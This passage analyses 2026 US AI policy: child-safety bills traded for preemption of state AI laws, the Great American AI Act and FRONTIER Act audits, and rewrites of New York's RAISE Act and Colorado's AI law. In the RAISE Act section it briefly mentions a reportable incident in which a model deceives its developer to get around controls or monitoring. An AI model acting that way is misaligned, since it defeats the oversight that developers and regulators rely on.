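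KOSA's Senate supporters objected mainly to the House bill's lack of a duty of care. The bill instead requires "reasonable policies" against listed harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate" before it passed the House (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). After the vote, he and Blackburn jointly called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026).

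By voice vote on 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA and three bills on children's use of AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). One of them, the CHATBOT Act, would require parental consent for minors' accounts and make AI companies direct suicidal children to crisis services. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reports that the SCREEN Act stalled after a 15–13 vote because the committee lacked a quorum.

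| | House KIDS Act | Senate committee's bills | Blackburn's package, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care for platforms | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI chatbots | Disclosure that they are AI; parental controls | Parental consent; crisis referrals; limits on advertising and memory | Family groups sought protections |
| Digital replicas | Not a main subject | Not covered | NO FAKES Act |
| State AI laws | Not preempted | No preemption reported | Some preempted |
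| Furthest step | Passed the House | Passed committee | No vote |

Cruz then wanted to take the bills to the Senate floor and negotiate with the House. As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have passed the other's version. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to introduce them again in the next one. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers.

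### Whether separate progress weakened the bargain

The House vote made child safety less useful as a bargaining chip because it let members support child-safety measures without affecting state AI laws. Duball cites the House's work as one reason for Trump's and Cruz's apparent reluctance to back Blackburn.

The House bill was not a full substitute, however, because it lacked both the duty of care and the NO FAKES Act. A huge Senate majority had already failed to make the House accept KOSA, but Trump might have persuaded House Republicans. Blackburn said in June that the White House had signalled its support for the duty of care. That support mattered more to her after the House left the duty out.

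The August committee vote probably weakened the bargain more. Republicans and Democrats unanimously approved the duty of care, apparently without asking for preemption in return. Committee leaders persuaded one senator to withdraw an amendment on mental-health advertising so that KOSA could advance as a clean bill. KOSA's supporters still needed help in the House, but they had less reason to accept preemption in exchange for help in the Senate.

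In June the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, opened a third route by filing amendments to the annual defence bill on sexual deepfakes and on lawsuits against companies that host child sexual abuse material. Each additional route made it harder to argue that children's protections depended on preemption.

### Did child safety bring preemption any votes?

The evidence that protections were offered in exchange for deregulation is stronger in the United States than in the EU. In the EU, nobody publicly described the ban on AI-generated intimate images as something given in return for delaying the AI Act. In the United States, reporters described an exchange while it was being negotiated, and Blackburn's office called the result "an AI preemption package" that included protections for children and creators.

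The offer seems to have had limited success. It won over Blackburn, at least as a negotiating partner, and reportedly softened Meta's position, but it got neither a presidential endorsement nor a recorded vote. Even if all 53 Republican senators had supported the package, it would have needed seven more votes to reach 60. KOSA's Democratic supporters were the obvious candidates, but they could vote for KOSA without preemption.

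Votes on the KIDS Act give some evidence of how preemption affected support. The version that advanced in March, with tighter limits on state laws, won no Democratic votes in committee. The June version let states be stricter and won a two-thirds majority of the House. This suggests that relaxing preemption helped, but the negotiators also added privacy protections, which may also have won votes. The comparison also concerns state laws on children's safety, not state AI laws.

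Child safety was therefore a plausible way to attract votes for preemption, but there is no evidence that it attracted enough. A vote on Blackburn's full package would have been a much better test. The lack of a vote could also be due to the calendar, since Duball counted only 33 remaining days in 2026 when both chambers were scheduled to work.

### What frontier safety stood to lose

None of the three measures would have replaced a state duty to assess or report severe risks from frontier models. The table compares the main duties in California's SB 53 with the nearest provisions in the package.

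| Duty under SB 53 | Nearest provision in the package |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for limiting catastrophic risk | KOSA's duty of care, which covers harms to minors on online platforms |
| Publish risk assessments with each new frontier model | None reported |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | KOSA's system for users to report harms to the platform |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use of models | None reported |

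Suppose a developer finds before release that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. SB 53 requires a large developer to apply its published safety framework and summarise its risk assessment when it releases the model. KOSA would not require the developer to look for this danger, because the bill's duty concerns harms to children who use a platform. The NO FAKES Act would apply only if the model copied someone's voice or likeness. Age verification might keep children away from the model, but an adult could still use it to make the virus.

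The Senate's separate chatbot bills would bind some of the same companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but they too would only protect children. Trump had signed an executive order in early June that included testing frontier models before release, but this testing was voluntary, so it would not have replaced a legal duty either.

The danger to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act depended on the scope of preemption. If Blackburn had limited preemption to the subjects of her child-safety bills, both frontier AI laws would probably have survived, and the main losers would have been states with stricter rules for children. The broad preemption that some White House officials wanted could have ended both frontier laws. Much stronger protections for children would not make up for that, because child-safety duties and frontier AI duties protect people from different things.

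By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a trade that addressed frontier risk directly. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but also require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in court. Cruz had cancelled an earlier committee session on AI, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

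Such a law could be stronger than SB 53, which does not let California stop a release. But the negotiators had published no text, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Republican Senator John Kennedy told Semafor that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the November elections, and probably in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). As of 29 November, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules.

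## The Great American AI Act: federal audits with a three-year freeze on state laws

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have made the largest AI developers hire outside auditors and blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal duties in place of the state ones it would have suspended. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a much shorter bill limited to frontier models. Congress had passed neither by early December.

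### What the draft required

The main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Lori Trahan, each would have to publish and follow a framework for limiting catastrophic risk. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. These duties closely follow California's SB 53. The reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that the draft would establish in law.

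The audits would go further than SB 53. CAISI would license private "independent verification organisations", and every large developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check that the developer was following its framework and judge whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. SB 53 leaves that judgement to the developer. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would happen twice a year and cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

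Auditors would report to CAISI, and any state attorney general could opt in to receive the same reports. Developers that broke the transparency rules could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Trahan's office put the centre's current funding at $15 million in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It called the increase an order of magnitude, but it is closer to sevenfold. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending.

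Much of the draft had little to do with frontier safety. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft incorporated several existing bipartisan bills. Employers announcing mass layoffs would have to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. The draft would also raise maximum fines for several kinds of fraud from $1 million to $2 million, fund AI teaching in schools and order a review of liquid cooling in data centres.

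Another clause extended a 2015 law through 2035. The law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust concerns. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes it as expiring, so the clause gave legislators a reason to pass the package regardless of their views on state AI laws.

### Where development ends

The freeze covered state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. McDonald Hopkins' *The Great American AI Act* quotes the draft's definition of development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". States could still regulate how people used or sold AI and enforce general laws, such as civil rights statutes. People could still sue over defective products.

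Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" three frontier AI laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It listed other laws as preempted, including a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. States would lose the power to enforce either group of laws, but federal rules would replace the three frontier laws. Smaller developers would have no federal equivalent of the training-data requirement, and voluntary standards would replace part of California's watermarking law.

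Even the frontier laws don't fit the definition perfectly. If a model already on sale helped someone make a biological weapon that seriously injured 60 people, SB 53 would require its developer to report the incident. California could argue that this duty regulates events after deployment, and the developer would reply that Congress meant to replace the whole law. The sponsors' list supports the developer, but a court would start with the federal statute's words.

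A state child-safety law for chatbots would survive the freeze if it governed the service. For example, a state could make companies direct suicidal teenagers to a crisis line. It would have more trouble requiring developers to train a model not to encourage self-harm, or to test it for that before release, because the training and testing happen before deployment. Similarly, a state could make employers tell applicants that software was ranking them, but perhaps could not make its developer check the training data for racial bias.

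*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), mainly argues that because developers control the training data and safety techniques, the core safety work happens at the stage states could no longer regulate. A state could punish a discriminatory result but could not require the work that would prevent it.

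*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to the legal analyst Charlie Bullock, argues that such critics overlook the word "model". A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is developing an application, which states could still regulate during the freeze. This argument works well for many small software firms, but less well where a company trains its own hiring model or where one developer makes both a model and the chatbot built on it. Those developers are often best able to fix the problem.

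### The case for the bargain, and the opposition

The sponsors had a better argument for preemption than their predecessors in 2025, because no federal law required audits of frontier developers. Maldonado, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, called the draft one of the most serious federal attempts yet at a national framework (*The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, 2026). Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who supports the draft, said it would avoid a patchwork of fifty state laws while letting states and parents protect children (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026).

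The House Democrats' AI commission announced within hours that it did not support the draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, 2026), the commission said the proposal "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue, but it didn't name the provisions it disliked. Tech Times also reported objections from labour unions and consumer advocates. The layoff disclosures evidently did not satisfy the unions, which is understandable because telling workers that AI contributed to their dismissal does not protect their jobs.

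Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". The most practical objection was to relying on private auditors. ARI argues in its own proposal that no independent market for AI safety audits exists yet, so the government should do the audits at first and hand them over gradually. Trahan's office, however, expected private auditors to be more agile than a federal regulator and better able to use the methods of the companies they examined.

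Private firms may well recruit specialists faster than a government agency. But a developer would choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient in order to keep the client. The draft's main protection was CAISI's power to revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent or used obsolete methods. That protection depends on CAISI's ability to recognise a bad audit, so the government would still need its own experts.

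The draft also made auditors immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. Few firms would take on this work without some immunity, because damages from a catastrophe could far exceed their assets. But the immunity means that a careless auditor would not have to pay damages, though it could still lose its licence and reputation.

The draft also had opponents on the right. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out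 of committee.

### The sponsors unbundle the package

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a 74-page bill that kept the frontier duties and dropped the provisions on jobs, education, fraud and cybersecurity. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Counting Obernolte, six members backed the bill, the same number as had backed the June draft, so removing most of the package did not visibly reduce support.

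The new bill also narrowed preemption. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. It would expressly protect state laws on harms to minors. The table compares the two proposals, listing types of law separately where preemption depends on what the law requires.

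| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Frozen for three years | Blocked with no end date, if "new" covers existing laws |
| Chatbots must refer suicidal minors to crisis services | Survives | Survives |
| Developers must test chatbots for harm to minors before release | Probably frozen | Survives |
| Employers must tell applicants about AI screening | Survives | Survives |
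| Developers must check hiring models for racial bias | Probably frozen | Probably survives |
| Developers must publish summaries of training data | Frozen | Probably survives, unless the summaries concern catastrophic risk |

This addressed most of ARI's examples, and some safety advocates who had criticised the June draft welcomed the change. But the clause on incident reporting, despite its "frontier" heading, covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", including a material failure of a safety measure. If a state required developers to report cases in which a chatbot's safeguards failed with a suicidal adult, a developer could argue that the federal law blocked that requirement.

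The word "new" creates a larger uncertainty. Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (2026) that the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But a court could read "new" to mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, so all three statutes would survive. Congress could settle this by naming the laws it wants to displace.

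### Comparing the federal duties with SB 53

As written, the two federal proposals would do more than SB 53, especially on audits and penalties. The FRONTIER Act divides developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Point | California's SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending; most above $5 billion and $10 billion |
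| Content | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Similar, plus audits of whether the framework is adequate | Annual compliance audits; assessments at least every six months for the top tier; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Start date | Already in force | Audits only after CAISI licenses auditors | Frameworks and compliance audits a year after enactment; assessments later |
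| Supervisor | State Office of Emergency Services | CAISI | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation; state attorney general | Up to $1 million a day; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

#### Scope

Under the revenue test in the June draft, a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing to sell could train a frontier model and avoid the heaviest duties. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, which had criticized this loophole, credits the FRONTIER Act with closing it and estimates that the top tier would contain roughly five companies.

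The July bill is weak in a different way because it would let the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the computing threshold.

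#### Content

For the largest developers, an auditor would have to decide whether a model's risk was acceptable. The bill defines risk as acceptable if the safeguards are good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a developer expects a model to produce benefits worth $100 billion, but the model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion, which is less than the expected benefit, so the model could pass on a simple calculation. Many people would not accept that gamble, particularly since much of the benefit would go to the developer's shareholders while everyone shared the danger. A developer could also help a model pass by forecasting larger benefits. The under secretary could write minimum requirements for assessments, but the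 definition itself doesn't limit the harm a sufficiently useful model may risk.

The bill gives auditors a reason to report problems. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to act on. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of the audit reports, so outsiders would see more than they do under SB 53.

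The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer was using it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed based on new findings. The bill would bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

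The June draft would have protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law and entitled victims of retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. The July FRONTIER Act omits these protections. Its preemption clause does not mention whistleblowers, so state protections for them would probably remain.

#### Start date

The FRONTIER Act does not delay its preemption clause. If Congress enacted it on 1 March 2027, and courts read it as displacing existing state laws, SB 53's duties would stop that day. The government would have until 28 August 2027 to set up the system for receiving incident reports, and developers would not need a federal safety framework until 1 March 2028. Assessments of the largest developers could begin later still, because the deadline for hiring an assessor is a year after the first suitable one gets a licence.

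For up to a year, there might be no American law requiring developers to follow their frameworks. Developers that already publish frameworks would probably leave them online, and those selling in the EU would still have duties there. Congress could easily close the gap in American law by keeping each state duty in force until its federal counterpart begins.

#### Supervisor and enforcement

Moving supervision to Washington is not necessarily a loss, but it makes safety depend more on whoever runs the Commerce Department. Trahan's office answered this objection to the June draft by noting that state attorneys general could enforce the federal duties if the federal government did not.

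That safeguard is weaker in the July bill than it sounds. A state attorney general could sue, but if the US attorney general brought a case over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore file its own case and settle it on lenient terms. The state could resume its case if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits, but not if the settlement counted as such a decision.

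#### When the three years end

Under the June draft, only the preemption of state laws would expire. The federal duties would continue, and California could resume enforcing SB 53, because Congress would have suspended the law without repealing it. Developers would then face both sets of duties unless Congress renewed the freeze. Trahan's office defended the expiration date as a way to keep Congress engaged.

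This default favoured the states, since supporters of preemption would need a second majority to keep it. States would still lose three years to update their laws, which is a long time given how quickly frontier models change. The FRONTIER Act reverses the default. Its preemption is narrower but permanent, so a state that found the federal audits inadequate in 2032 would have to persuade Congress to let it act. On frontier safety, the July bill restricts states more in this respect than the draft it replaced.

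### After the election

The FRONTIER Act was one of dozens of AI bills that members of both chambers had introduced by September, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The act will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first.

Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes preemption with weak federal duties less likely. Their AI commission rejected the June draft, and they will decide which bills reach the floor, while Obernolte will be in the minority. But Donald Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will therefore struggle to enact strict federal duties unless they offer him something he wants, most obviously some preemption. A revised FRONTIER Act could be the basis for that trade.

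House plans reported in November would instead keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24, they would have to meet the 24-hour deadline. This would preserve SB 53 wherever it required more than federal law, but developers would lose much of the uniformity that makes a federal law attractive to them. The House accepted the same arrangement for child safety in June.

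The annual defence bill was still pending in early December. Senators Grassley and Durbin filed amendments to it in June on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, but these would not create the missing federal duties on frontier models.

Meanwhile, the administration has sought audits without legislation. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI), which contains voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they have to choose auditors before they know all the standards.

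The accord could help create the auditing market that ARI finds missing, and it leaves SB 53 in force. It could also weaken the case for legislation if companies argue that they already submit to audits. But a company that misses the December deadline breaks no law, whereas California can penalize a large developer that ignores its own safety framework.

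## AI duties changed without an omnibus: the Biden order, New York and Colorado

Politicians have also weakened AI duties without an omnibus. Donald Trump ended a federal reporting duty for developers of large models in January 2025. New York rewrote its frontier AI law in March 2026, and two months later Colorado replaced its law on high-risk AI before the original had applied. On the whole, these revisions were no milder than the packages, which suggests that bundling is not the main threat to such duties.

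### The federal reporting duty

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which included the most powerful models. According to SC Media, developers had to report their plans, cybersecurity measures and red-teaming results to the federal government. Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration* adds that they had to share test results before releasing a model to the public. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous model before its release, but the reporting duty gave them no power to block it.

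Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, and cited AI's risks to national security and the public (CPO Magazine). The duty was binding, but because Congress had not voted on it, any later president could cancel it.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. He did it through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, an order that revoked a long list of Biden's measures (*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). According to Counsel Stack, the AI order was item (ggg), which makes it the 59th on the list. The revocation was therefore part of a bundle, though not a legislative one. The bundling made little difference, because Trump could have revoked the AI order by itself without anyone's vote.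 He had also promised the repeal during his campaign.

The revocation stopped the reports but did not undo agencies' finished work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, had already published guidance on AI misuse and an open-source platform for testing models. Companies could keep using both, but reports on old models are of little use for understanding new ones.

Three days later Trump signed a second order (Federal Register, 2025) directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. That review might have shown whether the reports were useful, but the duty to file them had already ended. Trump has since replaced that duty only with voluntary measures.

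### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it the following year through what New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes how Hochul has used this practice to sign bills she might otherwise have vetoed. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

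City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul's opening proposal copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. She objected that the legislature's bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The table compares that bill (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with the amended law (the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) and SB 53.

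| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amended law | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the amended law |
| Safety plan | Publish and implement a protocol; keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Publish and follow a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" catastrophic risk | Similar, but describes how the developer "approaches" risk |
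| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | January 2026 |

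#### Changes that matched California's law

The most important loss was the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The June bill treated most internal use, other than research and testing, as deployment, so the ban would have covered that too. A developer now has to assess catastrophic risks, publish a summary and follow its own framework. It can release the model if the framework allows it.

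Hochul's complaint about vagueness is partly fair. Legislators had not defined "unreasonable", so a developer might have learned what it meant only when the attorney general sued. But courts routinely apply similar tests in negligence cases, and legislators could have defined the term instead of dropping the ban.

The revenue test has the same loophole as the Great American AI Act's. Under the June bill, a start-up that spent $400 million training a frontier model but earned $20 million a year would have had every duty in the act. Under the amended law, it would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The law's penalties for poor reporting apply only to large developers, so the start-up could not be fined even for hiding an incident. City & State notes that the test also helps companies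 in countries such as China, because those companies generally have lower revenues.

Legislators also dropped a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The June bill counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing used to train it cost more than $5 million. A developer's cheaper version of its best model may now fall outside the law, even if it is nearly as capable.

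The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the 72-hour deadline, which legislators kept and newspaper accounts of the deal stressed. Under the June bill, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law, like California's, requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. If hackers copied a model that could help design biological weapons, its developer might not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt, when a warning would be much less useful.

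The new definition does include one kind of near miss. Developers must report it when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. But a model that broke into another company's servers without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone would probably not count unless the damage was catastrophic.

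Copying California made New York's law stricter in other ways. It now covers risks to more than 50 people, while the June bill's threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

#### Changes that went beyond California's

New York did not need the late start to match California, where SB 53 had applied since January 2026. The original New York text was due to take effect on 19 March, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), and Hochul signed the amendment eight days later. The stricter original therefore seems to have been in effect for just over a week, though nobody appears to have enforced it.

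Penalties fell to a tenth of the amounts legislators had passed. The $3 million penalty for repeat violations is still higher than California's, but it is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The June bill also expressly let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to comply, while the equivalent section now mentions only fines.

In return, legislators won a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs, so it relies less on the state budget than the EU's AI Office does on the EU budget. It has started slowly. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September, about three months before the law was due to start. Hochul also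 suggested that the state could require an AI "kill switch". By November the office had opened registration for developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Whether New York lost or gained protection depends on what Hochul would have done without the deal. If she would have vetoed the bill, New York gained protection, because it would otherwise have had no frontier AI law. Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, argued that the amended version went beyond SB 53, and its reporting deadline and new office do. But the amendment weakened the stricter text that Hochul had signed into law. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

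### Colorado's law on high-risk AI

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. It required developers and users of these systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by software because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* adds that some organisations using these systems would have needed risk-management measures. Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite reservations.

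#### A delay and then a replacement

Colorado's duties were set to start on 1 February 2026. Attempts to amend them failed during the 2025 legislative session, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). That August, legislators postponed them to 30 June 2026 in a special session. The bill went from introduction to signature in three days, according to Plural's *SB 25B-004* (2025). Its title includes the phrase "increase transparency for algorithmic systems", but in the legislature's official note on the bill's costs, *SB 25B-004*, Armstrong (2025) describes only a delay.

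*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law on 27 April 2026, after xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, about six weeks before the old duties were due to begin.

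The speed is a little misleading, because Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the replacement to several years of negotiation between supporters of stronger rules and people worried about costs. Many in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado.

As with the EU's sustainability package, opponents used the delay to change the duties before anyone had to comply. Colorado's delay is slightly better evidence that delay leads to cuts, because legislators passed it after failing to agree on cuts. But they were already trying to rewrite the law, and they might have kept more of it without the lawsuit.

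#### What the new law requires

The replacement removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, developers must instead tell the companies that use their software what it is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and where it is known to fail. Those companies must tell people when software will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role.

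The person can then correct factual errors and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software. The right is well designed, but companies have to offer it only where "commercially reasonable".

Suppose a landlord uses software to score rental applicants, and it rejects a woman because it has confused her with a tenant who was evicted. She can learn that software was involved, correct the record and ask the landlord to reconsider. Now suppose the software also rejects 30% of qualified Black applicants and 20% of equally qualified white ones. A rejected applicant sees only her own result, and the new law doesn't require the landlord or the developer to check for such a disparity. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but someone has to find the disparity before suing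 over it.

The two laws cover roughly the same decisions. DLA Piper describes the new one as narrower, while Morrison Foerster (2026) stresses that it still applies broadly to AI used in consequential decisions. It covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, so the new law is weaker mainly in what it requires companies to do.

The attorney general enforces the law but, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible.

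#### Another request for delay

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports in *A view from DC* that as of 20 November 2026 the duties were still due to begin on 1 January 2027. The attorney general has until that date to adopt detailed rules on explanations and human review. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules appear.

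The attorney general's office has kept the date but promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw reasonably objects that companies cannot rely on an informal promise. As with the EU's high-risk delay, the case for waiting is weaker for simple duties, such as telling an applicant that software is involved. Consumer groups, including EPIC, have asked for stronger rules instead.

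### Did the omnibus form matter?

The table scores New York's final law against the bill that Hochul signed, and Colorado's against its 2024 law.

| Point | Federal reporting duty | New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Diluted to zero | Diluted for developers with low revenue; basic duties reach more developers | Slightly diluted |
| Content | Nothing left to assess | Diluted: no ban on release, and fewer incidents to report | Diluted: no duty to prevent discrimination |
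| Start date | Nothing left to assess | Diluted: about nine months later | Diluted: eleven months later in total |
| Supervisor | Nothing left to assess | Reshaped, and probably strengthened: a specialist office | Same |
| Enforcement | Nothing left to assess | Diluted: maximum fines cut by 90% | Slightly diluted: 60 days to fix violations, until 2030 |

Colorado and the EU are the closest comparison because both wrote rules for AI in areas such as hiring and lending and then postponed them. The EU's omnibus delayed those rules by sixteen months, but providers will still have to manage risks and train their systems on suitable data. Colorado's single-subject law weakened its rules at least as much, because although the delay was shorter, the legislature also removed the central duty.

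Other differences may explain this. Colorado was defending its law in federal court, and it is a small market that companies could threaten to leave, whereas few large developers could realistically leave the EU. Whether a duty has begun also matters. The EU's frontier-model duties already applied and survived the omnibus almost intact, while New York and Colorado changed duties that had barely started or not started at all. Biden's reporting duty is an exception because it had already begun, but a president could end it alone.

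In Colorado, revising the AI rules in a separate bill made it clearer who was responsible for the changes. Legislators voted on AI rules alone, so none could justify voting for the replacement by citing a popular clause on another subject. In New York, the public could compare two complete texts, although the governor and legislative leaders had settled the main changes in private. Colorado's process was not fully transparent either, and the title of its short 2025 delay bill was as unhelpful as an omnibus bill's.

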